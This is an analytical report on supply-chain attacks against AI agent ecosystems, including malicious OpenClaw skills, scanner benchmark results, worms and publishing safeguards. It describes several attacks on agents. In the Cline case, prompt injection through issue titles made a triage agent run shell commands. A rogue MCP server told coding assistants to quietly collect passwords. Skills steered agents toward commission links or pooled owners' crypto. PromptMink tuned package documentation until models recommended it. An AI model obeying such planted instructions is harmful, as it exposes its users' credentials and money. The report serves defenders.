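A few days later OpenClaw added scanning by VirusTotal. ClawHub looks up a hash of each uploaded skill in VirusTotal's database, and if there is no match, an AI model analyses the contents. Verma (2026), in *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps*, reports that the system automatically approves skills classified as safe, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. The registry also runs a second scanner, ClawScan. OpenClaw called the VirusTotal check "one layer" and promised more.

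Unit 42 studied the registry from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked.

Two of them posed as assistants for TradingView, a website for financial charts. Like the original campaign, they used a false prerequisite, but with new servers and different malware. One had passed the automated audit and the other had no verdict.

A third skill began with a malicious command, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files to save time. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly disclosed the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. VirusTotal rated it clean. Unit 42's report gives ClawScan's verdict as "in review" in the text but "pass" in a caption.

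The remaining two skills worked without malware. One, called money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers. It had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before each answer and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without releasing a new version, so a scan at upload could not have covered later changes. The other skill had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the skill's operator bought first, at the lowest price.

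OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

The five skills show that the screening had several kinds of gaps, but not how often it failed, because Unit 42 doesn't state how many skills it examined. *MalSkills* provides broader evidence of such gaps. It reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in ClawHub and two other registries, all of which already advertised security checks. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such skills and whose products now include Koi's.

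### How well scanners work

Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners built for skills, some of them in more than one mode, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 presumably harmless ones. Only 703 of the malicious skills came from real attackers, and 27 from the scanners' own test files. The researchers had a language model write the other 3,214 because the real ones were too alike. To do this, they defined 108 types of attack by combining kinds of harm, ways of delivering it and places to hide it, then generated examples of each from real malware, known manipulative prompts and legitimate skills.

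A coding agent then ran every generated skill in a sealed container while software recorded its files, processes and network connections. A skill entered the benchmark only if the records, or a second language model acting as judge, confirmed the intended behaviour. This standard was weaker than it sounds for attacks made purely of instructions, because the judge also accepted cases in which the agent noticed the attack and refused.

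| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | False alarms among 4,000 harmless skills | Caught among the 703 real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with language model | 98.4% | 937 | 92–96% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 98.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 620 | 74.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 87.9% |

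Guo and colleagues rank VirusTotal second at detecting the real attacks. But their figures for individual kinds of harm imply that Sentry's scanner caught between 92% and 96% of those attacks, which would put VirusTotal third.

VirusTotal's two detection rates differ so much because real attackers mostly delivered conventional malware, which antivirus engines can detect. It caught 99.3% of the skills that did this, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly. The real samples also came largely from public disclosures, so antivirus companies had time to add them to their databases. Scanners that use a language model did better across the range of attacks, though their results were uneven. Tencent's caught 99.2% of attacks in code and 74.8% of attacks in instructions. Attacks in instructions are harder to detect because harmless skills also give the agent a role and rules to follow,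 so a scanner has to check whether those rules serve the skill's advertised purpose.

Neither detection rate predicts how well a scanner would do on next month's uploads. The full benchmark weights rare and common attacks about equally, and the real samples come mainly from a few campaigns that attackers can abandon once scanners recognise them.

False alarms limit automatic blocking. If 10,000 new skills arrived and 1% were malicious, Sentry's scanner would, at the benchmark's rates, catch 98 of the 100 malicious skills but also flag about 2,300 harmless ones, so only one flagged skill in 25 would be malicious. VirusTotal would flag about ten harmless skills. It would miss most of the malicious ones, but only about 12 if they resembled the real attacks. A registry could reasonably let VirusTotal block skills automatically and send Sentry's results to human reviewers.

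However, VirusTotal's four false alarms probably understate how often it flags harmless skills. The harmless skills in the test were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub that had passed the registry's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so any skill it had wrongly blocked was less likely to be in the sample.

### Whether to curate the registry

If scanners can't reliably identify malicious skills, the registry's operator could verify publishers' identities and have people review skills before release. Two accounts together published about a thousand malicious packages. That would have been far harder if the operator had verified each publisher's identity and limited new publishers to a few skills at first. Verification would also let the operator ban people instead of accounts, which are easier to replace. Antiy compares ClawHub with mobile app stores, whose operators adopted a mix of pre-release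 review, automated analysis, spot checks and user reports after long experience with malicious apps. Bhardwaj (2026) reports in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that Anthropic already offers a curated repository of skills for its own agents.

Review takes a lot of labor, though. Guo and colleagues cite a rise in daily submissions on major platforms from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. At 20 minutes per skill, 500 daily submissions would keep about 21 full-time reviewers busy, not counting updates. A verified name also doesn't prove good intentions. The publisher of money-radar might well have passed an identity check, and anyone who stole a verified account would inherit its standing.

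The more serious objection is that a curator decides who may take part. An operator who can refuse a password stealer can also refuse a competitor's product or delay it for a month. This power can do damage even when nobody abuses it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, most of the skills that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed as malicious were legitimate, including password managers and security-testing tools. A cautious reviewer might reject all of them. Identity checks would also exclude developers who have good reasons to stay anonymous. ClawHub's reporting rule gives some of this power to anyone with three accounts, who can hide a rival's skill until a moderator steps in.

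The objection is especially strong here because the same project, now under a non-profit foundation, runs both the dominant runtime and its registry. Control of WordPress's plugin directory has already been used against an opponent in a commercial dispute.

The power that curation gives ClawHub depends on whether users can get skills elsewhere. OpenClaw users can load skills from a local folder, and other registries exist, so an author whom ClawHub rejected would lose most of their audience but not all of it. They would lose the rest if OpenClaw began to accept only skills that ClawHub had approved. It seems better to show users a reviewed collection by default, keep an open section behind a clear warning, and let other organisations publish their own approved lists. Attackers would move to the open section, where they would find fewer victims. Honest newcomers would start there too, so the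 operator should still give them published rules, reasons for a rejection and a way to appeal.

Some protections don't require anyone to decide who may publish. *ClawdPwned* proposes that each skill declare the permissions it needs and receive only the credentials for its own task, and that the user confirm each sensitive action. Permissions alone would not have stopped the email skill, which needed access to email to do its job. A confirmation that listed every recipient would have exposed the hidden copy if the user had read the list.

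## Cline and MemOS: agents as a route for compromised code

On ClawHub, a person usually had to choose the skill. But agents can also read text from strangers, add packages to a project, and work inside the automated systems that publish software. An attacker who can steer an agent at any of these points may not have to fool a person.

### Cline: an agent that read strangers' bug reports

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs inside code editors and, as a separate program, from the command line. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) reports that the only change besides the version number was an install script that put the latest OpenClaw on the user's machine. The main program file had the same hash as in the previous release.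 Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to The Hacker News, and Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Plate (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start OpenClaw's background service. But an attacker could just as easily have used the same token to publish a password stealer.

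It is less certain how the attacker got the token. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude, to answer new issues (bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can file). In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (writing as adnanthekhan) found that each issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt and that the agent could run shell commands. A title containing the right instructions could therefore make the agent install a package the attacker chose. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only meant to read. The attack worked in every test Khan ran on a copy of the repository.

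The agent had no permission to publish anything or to change Cline's code, but its job shared a cache of build files with the job that released a test version every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with files that the nightly job would later load. The nightly job held the publishing tokens, which also worked for ordinary releases.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January and got no substantive answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline's staff removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials. They replaced the tokens for the editor extension, which has five million installs by the company's count, but deleted the wrong npm token. An npm management page showed no active tokens, so they thought they had finished. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working npm credentials for Cline. He passed this on, and Cline replied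 that it had revoked every earlier token. The attacker used the token they had missed a week later.

There is good circumstantial evidence that the attacker got in through the issue-handling agent. Nightly releases failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of a cache-tampering tool that Khan had published, and Rizwan attributes the incident to the agent's vulnerability. However, Rizwan does not identify the attacker or an issue that triggered the theft. Khan describes the agent only as "the most obvious path" into the cache, and says that whoever published version 2.3.0 had "presumably" exploited the same flaw. The Hacker News states that this "is exactly what happened", but the same article says the attacker is unknown. The agent probably exposed the token, but the confirmed cause is that Cline left a compromised token active.

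### PromptMink: a malicious package in an agent's commit

When a coding agent needs a function that a project lacks, it often looks for a package that provides it. Jiang and colleagues point out that agents treat installation as a routine step and not as a security decision. They also describe attackers registering package names that models tend to make up, so that an agent trying to install one of these packages installs the attacker's code.

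Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, describes a campaign that may have exploited this habit. The security company ReversingLabs named it PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Over seven months the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages. Some were bait packages, which offered functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. Each bait package listed many popular dependencies along with a few malicious ones that stole secrets. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers uploaded identical code under a new name the same day and made the bait package depend on it, so the bait package kept whatever reputation it had built up.

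On 28 February 2026, one of these bait packages became a dependency of openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous agent for trading cryptocurrency. The commit (a recorded change to the source code) that added it lists Claude Opus as co-author. The bait package in turn depended on a malicious package that could expose the keys to users' wallets.

The co-author label shows that the model took part in the change, but not whether the model picked the package or a person asked for it by name. ReversingLabs found another case from January, in which a bot on Moltbook, a forum for agents, wrote that the same package had a function the bot needed to launch a cryptocurrency token. This suggests that the bot chose the package itself, though a bot's account of its own choices is weak evidence.

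Pezo infers from the number of packages and their boastful documentation that coding agents may have been the real target. Two known users are weak evidence for this. His point about testing is more persuasive. Before releasing a package, an attacker can run the same model that developers use and rewrite the documentation until the model recommends the package, which is much harder to do with human developers. The attackers also moved their code into compiled files, which a model cannot easily read, and one package grew from 5.1 kilobytes to about 85 megabytes as a result.

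### MemOS: malicious code that ran on recall

MemTensor's MemOS stores information that an agent can use in later sessions. A plugin connects it to OpenClaw and fetches relevant memories before the agent handles a prompt. On 23 September 2026, an attacker published three malicious versions of this plugin on npm and one malicious version of the MemoryOS library on PyPI. In *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, Zanki (2026) reported for the security company Socket that both packages installed programs that steal developers' secrets. *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (The Hacker News, 2026) brings together further analyses by Aikido, SafeDep and StepSecurity.

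The plugin launched the malicious program, sckit, when OpenClaw's gateway started and every time the agent recalled a memory. At each recall it also passed the user's prompt to sckit, so a password typed into a chat was exposed even if it was not saved in any file. npm's new default of blocking install scripts would not have stopped this, because the plugin did not rely on one. The Python version ran as soon as a program loaded the library.

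SafeDep found that the attacker pushed commits that extracted publishing tokens from MemTensor's release system. According to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, Socket instead suspected a compromised account, because an account with a history of legitimate releases had published the npm releases without the normal build. Both can be true if the attacker hijacked a maintainer's GitHub account and used it to push the commits. 林 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* that the commits did come from that maintainer's account.

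SafeDep found that sckit contains templates for inserting itself into npm packages, Python packages and GitHub workflows. Socket said more cautiously that text inside the program suggested it "may be able to republish packages" with stolen tokens. 林 reports that nobody had observed it spreading further as of 26 September. But SafeDep also found that sckit takes instructions from a server the attacker controls, so the attacker may not have ordered it to spread yet. The malicious npm versions were still available when The Hacker News published its article.

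### Packages that republish themselves

Other malware has already spread this way. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes the cycle. A developer installs a poisoned package, and the malicious code steals publishing credentials and republishes itself in every package those credentials can reach. Anyone who installs one of those packages may start the cycle again. Much of this malware belongs to or imitates the Shai-Hulud family. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) dates that family's earlier campaign to 2025.

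A wave of poisoned npm packages in August 2026 began with the account of the maintainer of keyv, a JavaScript storage library. OSV's *MAL-2026-11658* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms that the worm listed every package a stolen token controlled and republished each one. According to The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026), SafeDep verified 353 poisoned versions of 79 packages. Aikido reported at least 868 packages, but there was no complete public list to check that total against.

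The number of compromised packages is a poor measure of how many times a worm has passed from one victim to the next. In May, only one hijacked account was needed to publish 639 malicious versions of the @antv packages in an hour, according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. The identical file turned up 111 days later in four other packages and got past npm's new malware scan, even though its hash had been public for months.

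CanisterWorm, which hit nearly 50 npm packages in March, may come from the group behind the thefts from Trivy and LiteLLM. iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm* reports that Aikido made this connection, while Socket made no firm attribution. The attackers released one version with a harmless test string in place of a back door, apparently to check that the worm could spread.

Some of these worms also use the victim's own agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* describes a February campaign, SANDWORM_MODE, that added a rogue MCP server to the settings of coding assistants. The server instructed the assistant to quietly collect passwords and keys. Deleting the infected package would not remove the server, so a victim also has to check the agent's settings.

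Attackers have targeted companies that make software for building agents. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* lists the SDKs of Mistral AI, a French model developer, among more than 170 packages compromised on 11 May. In October someone published a malicious version of the SDK for Tensorlake, a service that runs agents in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers detected it about 11 minutes after publication. The SDK averages 12,000 downloads a week, so if downloads are spread evenly, about 13 would have happened before detection.

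### When a compromise grows

A simple model from epidemiology shows when such a worm grows and when it dies out:

$$R = c \times s \times p$$

Here $c$ is the number of other projects or agents that each compromised one reaches, $s$ is the share of those that run the affected implementation, and $p$ is the chance that a project or agent running that implementation runs the malicious code. $R$ is the average number of new compromises that each one causes, assuming that everyone who runs the code also passes it on. The worm grows if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1.

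Suppose that $c = 10$ and $p = 0.2$. These numbers are illustrative, since the incident reports don't supply real ones. If 80% of the network runs the affected implementation, then

$$R = 10 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 1.6,$$

and one compromise leads to about 110 new ones in the tenth round alone. If only 40% runs it, $R = 0.8$, and the whole outbreak averages $1/(1 - 0.8) = 5$ compromises, including the first. With these values of $c$ and $p$, the dividing line is a share of 50%.

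This strengthens the case for running several implementations. Splitting the network only limits the size of the largest incident when the threat is an ordinary bad release, but it can also reduce the expected loss from a worm by bringing $R$ below 1.

The split has to be in the component the worm uses, though. A Shai-Hulud package runs when npm installs it, so two different agent runtimes are both exposed if they install their packages from npm. For attacks made of text, the shared component may be the model. Jiang and colleagues describe a "Viral Agent Loop", in which an agent reads malicious instructions and repeats them in output that other agents read. This would not require a flaw in anyone's code, and switching to another runtime might not help if it used the same model.

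The formula also assumes random mixing, meaning that the ten projects or agents reached are a random sample of the whole network. But a company might run a hundred copies of one agent, which deal mostly with each other. Suppose that 40% of the network runs the affected implementation, that a fraction $a$ of each affected agent's contacts are certain to run it too, and that the rest are random. The share that matters is then $a + (1 - a) \times 0.4$, which gives

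$$R = 10 \times 0.2 \times (0.4 + 0.6a) = 0.8 + 1.2a.$$

$R$ exceeds 1 when $a$ is greater than one-sixth. If half the contacts are copies of the same agent, $R$ is 1.4, so the worm spreads even though the agent's share of the whole network is below the dividing line. The spread slows once most of the cluster is compromised, but by then the worm has had many chances to reach other clusters.

Identical agents also tend to make the same choices, which makes the average value of $p$ misleading. An average of 0.2 could mean that each agent independently has a 20% chance of running a malicious package, or that one lure in five works on every agent and the other four work on none. In the second case, with a share of 40%, $R$ is $10 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 4$ for the lure that works and zero for the others. An attacker who tests lures on the same model beforehand, as Pezo says PromptMink's creators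 could, would release only the one that works.

### Limiting what an agent can pass on

An agent that sorts bug reports has to read files and post replies, but it rarely needs a shell. Rizwan concludes that giving a model shell access while it reads untrusted text amounts to giving every GitHub user that access. Cline has since removed the agent and says that any future automation will be read-only. A project that wants an agent to reproduce reported crashes will have to let it run code, but could do so on a temporary machine that shares nothing with the release system. Restricting the agent's GitHub permissions is not enough, because Cline had done that and an attacker could still get around the restrictions through the cache.

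Developers should also isolate installation. Tensorlake's product confines the code that agents run, but developers install its SDK on their ordinary machines, where the malicious script ran. Installing packages in a container with no credentials would have left the script with much less to steal. This would not have been enough against the MemOS plugin, whose malicious code ran later, inside the working agent. A plugin like that should run as a separate process, with only its own key and network access only to its memory service. It would still receive the user's prompts, which it needs to work, but it could not send them directly to an attacker's server.

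Defending against PromptMink requires an earlier check. An agent could propose a new dependency and wait for a person to approve it. The reviewer would also have to look at indirect dependencies, since the bait package was clean. This takes time, and a reviewer who gets fifty requests a day will probably start approving them without looking. It may be more practical to let agents freely use packages the project has already approved and to ask a person only about new ones.

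The most valuable control against worms is to deny publishing rights to any agent that reads untrusted text. In the example with $R = 1.6$, suppose only half of the projects that run the malicious code hold a credential that can publish packages. The worm can then republish itself from only half of them, and $R$ falls to 0.8, the same effect as halving the implementation's share of the network. In practice, this means running releases as a separate job that does not load cached files from any other job. Khan also recommends publishing nightly versions under a different package name, with credentials that work only for that package. Old tokens also have to be revoked. Plate notes that Cline already had trusted publishing, but the attacker bypassed it with a long-lived token.

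Cline now tests each revoked token to confirm it no longer works. The order of the owner's steps after a theft can also matter. According to Mishcon de Reya, the malware in Tensorlake's SDK monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen and, under some conditions, could erase the user's home directory if someone revoked one. It is therefore safer to shut down the infected machine first, then immediately revoke its tokens from another machine.

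## Signing, pinning and waiting: what the safeguards stop

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM and Cline both used long-lived publishing tokens, a type npm had already begun to remove. According to The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026), npm revoked its permanent tokens in December 2025 and moved developers to session tokens that typically last two hours. Two months later, developers could still create 90-day tokens that worked without two-factor authentication. Short-lived tokens also do little against phishing, because a thief needs only minutes to upload a package.

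### What trusted publishing proves

Trusted publishing does away with the stored token. Datadog Security Labs' *decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* describes it as a policy for who may publish a package and from where. It works in three steps:

1. The maintainer registers a GitHub repository and a workflow file as the package's publisher.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token.
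3. npm compares the token with the registered entry. If they match, npm exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

This lets npm check that a particular workflow in a particular repository made the upload, but not who started the workflow or whether the code is safe.

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed that npm had been checking even this claim incorrectly. GitHub gives every repository a permanent numeric ID and includes it in the identity token, but npm compared only the repository's name, as Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could often take the old name and publish new versions of the package. Bloom's researchers did this with a package of their own. Their release carried a valid provenance attestation because the build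 had run in a repository with that name.

Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages. They averaged only several hundred downloads a month each, so most were minor. Nobody knows whether an attacker ever used the flaw. GitHub confirmed the problem on 9 June, three days after Bloom reported it, but did not announce a fix until 2 October. npm now ties each publisher entry to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful release, and unused entries expire after 48 hours. It is unclear whether npm has corrected entries used to publish packages before the change.

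GitHub could fix that flaw in one place. An attacker who can start the right workflow is harder to stop. On 9 September 2026, someone used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious version of dforge-mcp, a package that runs an MCP server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports that the attacker edited the release workflow so that any change to the main branch would start it. npm accepted the upload, and the malicious version was the latest release for about 36 minutes.

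In June, an attacker using a Red Hat maintainer's account put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches and published more than 30 packages containing a worm. Boost Security Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) notes that the attacker never touched the protected main branch. The packages passed npm's checks and carried valid attestations.

Trusted publishing gives attackers a reason to steal a maintainer's GitHub account, and they are already targeting maintainers. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about Node.js, describes a campaign in which professional-sounding strangers asked maintainers of very popular packages to install "review software". Requiring a second maintainer's approval would stop a thief with one stolen account, but many agent tools have only one maintainer.

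### Attestations and the builds behind them

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build process produced a package. On npm, a workflow proves its identity to Sigstore, a public signing service that keeps a public log of the signatures. Users can then check that a package came from the expected repository, which exposes a lookalike package built elsewhere.

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, all with valid attestations. The project behind the build security standard Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, 2026) describes how they did it. One of TanStack's workflows ran code submitted by a stranger. That code left tampered files in a cache, and the release workflow later loaded them, much as in the attack on Cline. The attackers' code then took the release workflow's identity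 token from memory and used it to publish the packages. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and workflow, so a user who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

The SLSA project says that npm's attestations reach only Level 2 of its standard, although several reports said the packages met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated, so that one cannot tamper with another's cache, reach the signing key, or affect the environment of a later build. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but its conclusion follows from these requirements. TanStack's build violated all three isolation requirements, and a build service that enforced them would have blocked the route through the cache.

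Level 3 also changes whom users have to trust. On GitHub, a project currently reaches it by calling a shared release workflow instead of writing its own. If most agent projects called the same workflow, its maintainers would control another dominant component.

According to SLSA, a much simpler check would have caught the TanStack attack within minutes: an alert whenever a failed workflow run publishes a package. Both runs that published malicious packages failed, because a test found a problem after the attackers had used the token. Such an alert would rarely be a false alarm, since a failed run should not publish anything.

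No build service could have stopped the attack on keyv, the JavaScript storage library whose maintainer lost control of his account in August. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, a commentary, points out that the attacker put the malicious code directly into the project's main branch. GitHub then built what the repository contained and signed an accurate record of the build.

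The latest version of the SLSA standard tries to address this with source attestations, which record whether anyone reviewed a change and which protections were active. A user could refuse any release that contains unreviewed changes. This rule would have excluded the malicious keyv release unless the attacker had controlled a second reviewer's account, but it would also exclude every honest project with a single maintainer. For now, it is probably more useful for the few components that most of a network runs than for every package.

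### Comparing a package with its source

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, byte for byte. An independent group, called a rebuilder, can then compile the source on its own machines and compare the result with the published package. A match is evidence that the package contains what its source would produce, and no one has to trust the original build service.

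Rebuilding the package from source and comparing the result with the published version would have exposed the TanStack attack, because the malicious code came from a cache and would not have appeared in a clean rebuild. It would also have flagged LiteLLM 1.82.8, which had no matching release on GitHub to rebuild. It would not have caught the keyv attack, because the rebuilder would have compiled the attacker's code and reported a match.

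The comparison also takes time, so a user who installs a package in its first hour may get it before any rebuilder has finished. SLSA describes an alternative in which users install the rebuilder's copy. They are then safe from a compromise of the original build service, but they depend on the rebuilder's security.

### A pinned server that kept changing

Pinning fixes the exact version of a component and ideally its cryptographic hash. A matching hash proves that the file is identical to the one recorded earlier, but not that the earlier file was safe. A lock file can therefore pin a malicious version, and CloudSEK advises treating any lock file that names the malicious version of dforge-mcp as a sign of compromise.

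Pinning a server's version can also leave its dependencies free to change. In *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, Zorz (2026) reports that James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, examined the MCP servers on an administrator's workstation. The settings for each server named an exact release or commit, but one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP SDK.

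The cause was uvx, a program that downloads and runs a Python package in one step. The server's developers had supplied a lock file with hashes, but uvx did not use it. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it resolved the dependencies again, as npm does for OpenClaw.

It did this often enough to matter. One server started 162 times in a week, mostly from a cached copy, but the cache held 19 separate builds of the same release, made about two days apart. The formula from the opening section gives a rough idea of the risk. If rebuilds happen at random times, at an average rate of one every two days, the chance of fetching a bad dependency that is available for three hours is

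$$f = 1 - e^{-0.5 \times 3/24} \approx 6\%.$$

That figure applies to each bad release among dozens of dependencies, so the overall risk is higher. The damage could also be severe, because the MCP servers on this workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from its own lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at every install or image build. The sample was not random, and Corelight sells network monitoring, but anyone can check the installation instructions. Lagermann's remark that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one such server is weaker evidence, since he doesn't say how many he asked.

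The remedy worked in a small test. Corelight installed five servers once from lock files with hashes, turned off their update checks and launched the installed copies directly. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their lists of packages never changed.

However, frozen software misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of the server's packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day. For the servers he maintains, Lagermann checks for known vulnerabilities every night and updates an affected server the next morning. This keeps most of the benefit of pinning, because the software changes only when there is a reason to change it, but it requires ongoing maintenance.

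A version number is also a weaker pin than a hash, because one PyPI release can contain several files. Before July 2026, an attacker with a stolen publishing token could add a malicious file to an old release that many people had pinned. PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), their guidance for Google. The paper cites LiteLLM as an example of the danger, but the attacker there published new versions, which the rule would have allowed.

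### An attacker inside the marketplace

All these checks depend on where the user gets the information to check against. On 29 October 2026, users of the code editor Cursor received a malicious version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through the editor's own extension marketplace. It was available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected up to 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

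The extension tried to give the attacker permanent login access to the user's machine. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that this failed on most Mac and Windows machines because turning on the remote login service required administrator rights. The extension did send the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys. An attacker could use those names to choose the most valuable machines for a second attack.

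Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) relays Cursor's later account of the attack. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for Cursor, had exposed an access key. The attacker used it to copy records of old sessions with Cursor's coding agent, some of which contained unredacted credentials. With those credentials, the attacker reached Cursor's internal tools and eventually used a stolen internal credential to put the altered extension into the marketplace's cache. The extension therefore reached users without passing through whatever review the marketplace had.

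Nothing suggests that the attacker got into Anthropic. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed this with Anthropic and found no malicious copies in its own marketplace or on npm. The security company Phorion said it had found one on Open VSX, another extension marketplace, but a researcher at Manifold Security disputes that finding.

Trusted publishing protects the route from a developer to a registry, but this attacker came in after that point. Checking the publisher's name would not have helped either, because the listing really was Anthropic's. The editor could have caught the attack by checking each extension against a hash or signature obtained directly from Anthropic. A hash supplied by the marketplace would offer much less protection, since an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash.

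### Waiting a day

Most of these malicious releases did not last long. The bad version of dforge-mcp was current for 36 minutes, LiteLLM's were available for about two and a half hours, Cline's for eight hours and the Claude Code extension for eleven. A user could have avoided all four by refusing to install anything less than a day old. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend a delay of at least 24 hours, which some package managers can enforce through a setting, but they warn that older versions silently ignore it. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days by default since July 2026.

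Axios, the library for web requests, is a good test of a waiting rule because it was widely used. Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the two malicious versions were live for about 2 hours 53 minutes and 2 hours 15 minutes. Under a 24-hour rule, the first version would not have been eligible for installation until about 21 hours after it was removed. The rule would also have blocked the malicious dependency, which the attacker had published only shortly before the new axios versions. A more patient attacker could have published the dependency days in advance, but not the new versions of axios, because users would have started installing those at once.

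A delay only helps if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack* (Desimone, 2026) describes a monitor that Joe Desimone, who works for the software company Elastic, had built three days before the attack. The monitor watched for new releases of the 15,000 most downloaded packages on npm and PyPI. For each release, it downloaded the old and new versions without running them, listed the differences and asked a language model whether the change was malicious. The model flagged axios even though the attacker had only added a new dependency and put no harmful code in axios itself.

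Others noticed signs of the attack independently of the monitor. When Desimone contacted his colleagues, they were already responding to alerts from a machine that had installed the package, though they didn't yet know how it had become infected. Another researcher had also noticed the compromise. Desimone tried to tell npm, but his email bounced and the security form returned an error, so he posted the details publicly.

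Desimone saw no false alarms in the three days before the axios alert. This is encouraging, but the test was short. If false alarms occur at random, three days without one is compatible with a true rate of up to about one a day, which would still be manageable. There is less evidence on how many attacks the monitor would miss. That evidence covers two attacks, and Desimone had used the first, on the telephone library Telnyx, to write the model's instructions.

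If everyone waited a day before installing new releases, some attacks would probably go unnoticed until the delay ended and then reach everyone at once. The alerts at Elastic depended on someone installing axios, and FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM attack only because the malware crashed an engineer's machine. Desimone's monitor did not need anybody to install axios. More monitors that read new releases without running them would avoid the problem, as would giving different users different waiting times.

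The delay also holds back fixes. Once a maintainer publishes a security fix, an attacker can compare the new version with the old one to find the hole, and users who wait a day stay exposed for that day. Let $b$ be the number of malicious releases a year among a user's dependencies that others would catch within the delay, and $f$ the chance that the user would otherwise have installed each one. Let $k$ be the number of urgent fixes a year, $D$ the delay in days, and $q$ the chance per day that someone attacks the user through a hole that is still open. If both kinds of attack do equal harm, the delay is worthwhile when

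$$q < \frac{b f}{k D}.$$

Suppose each year brings one malicious release and ten urgent fixes, and a machine waits one day before installing any new release. If the machine rebuilds its environment every two days, $f$ is about 6%, as with Corelight's server, so the delay helps on balance only if $q$ is below 0.6%. That may be true of a laptop, but a model gateway that anyone on the internet can reach could easily face a higher risk. For a build server that fetches packages every hour, $f$ is about 95%, and the limit on $q$ rises to 9.5%. These inputs are illustrative, but they suggest that build servers should wait, and that exposed services should wait only if they can make exceptions for urgent fixes.

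Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends such an exception, with a short review period for ordinary updates and a faster route for urgent, verified security patches. Verification matters because an attacker can call a malicious release a security fix. The axios attacker controlled the maintainer's GitHub account as well as his npm account, so a notice on the project's own page would prove little. Someone outside the project should confirm that the vulnerability exists, or the user's security team should read the change.

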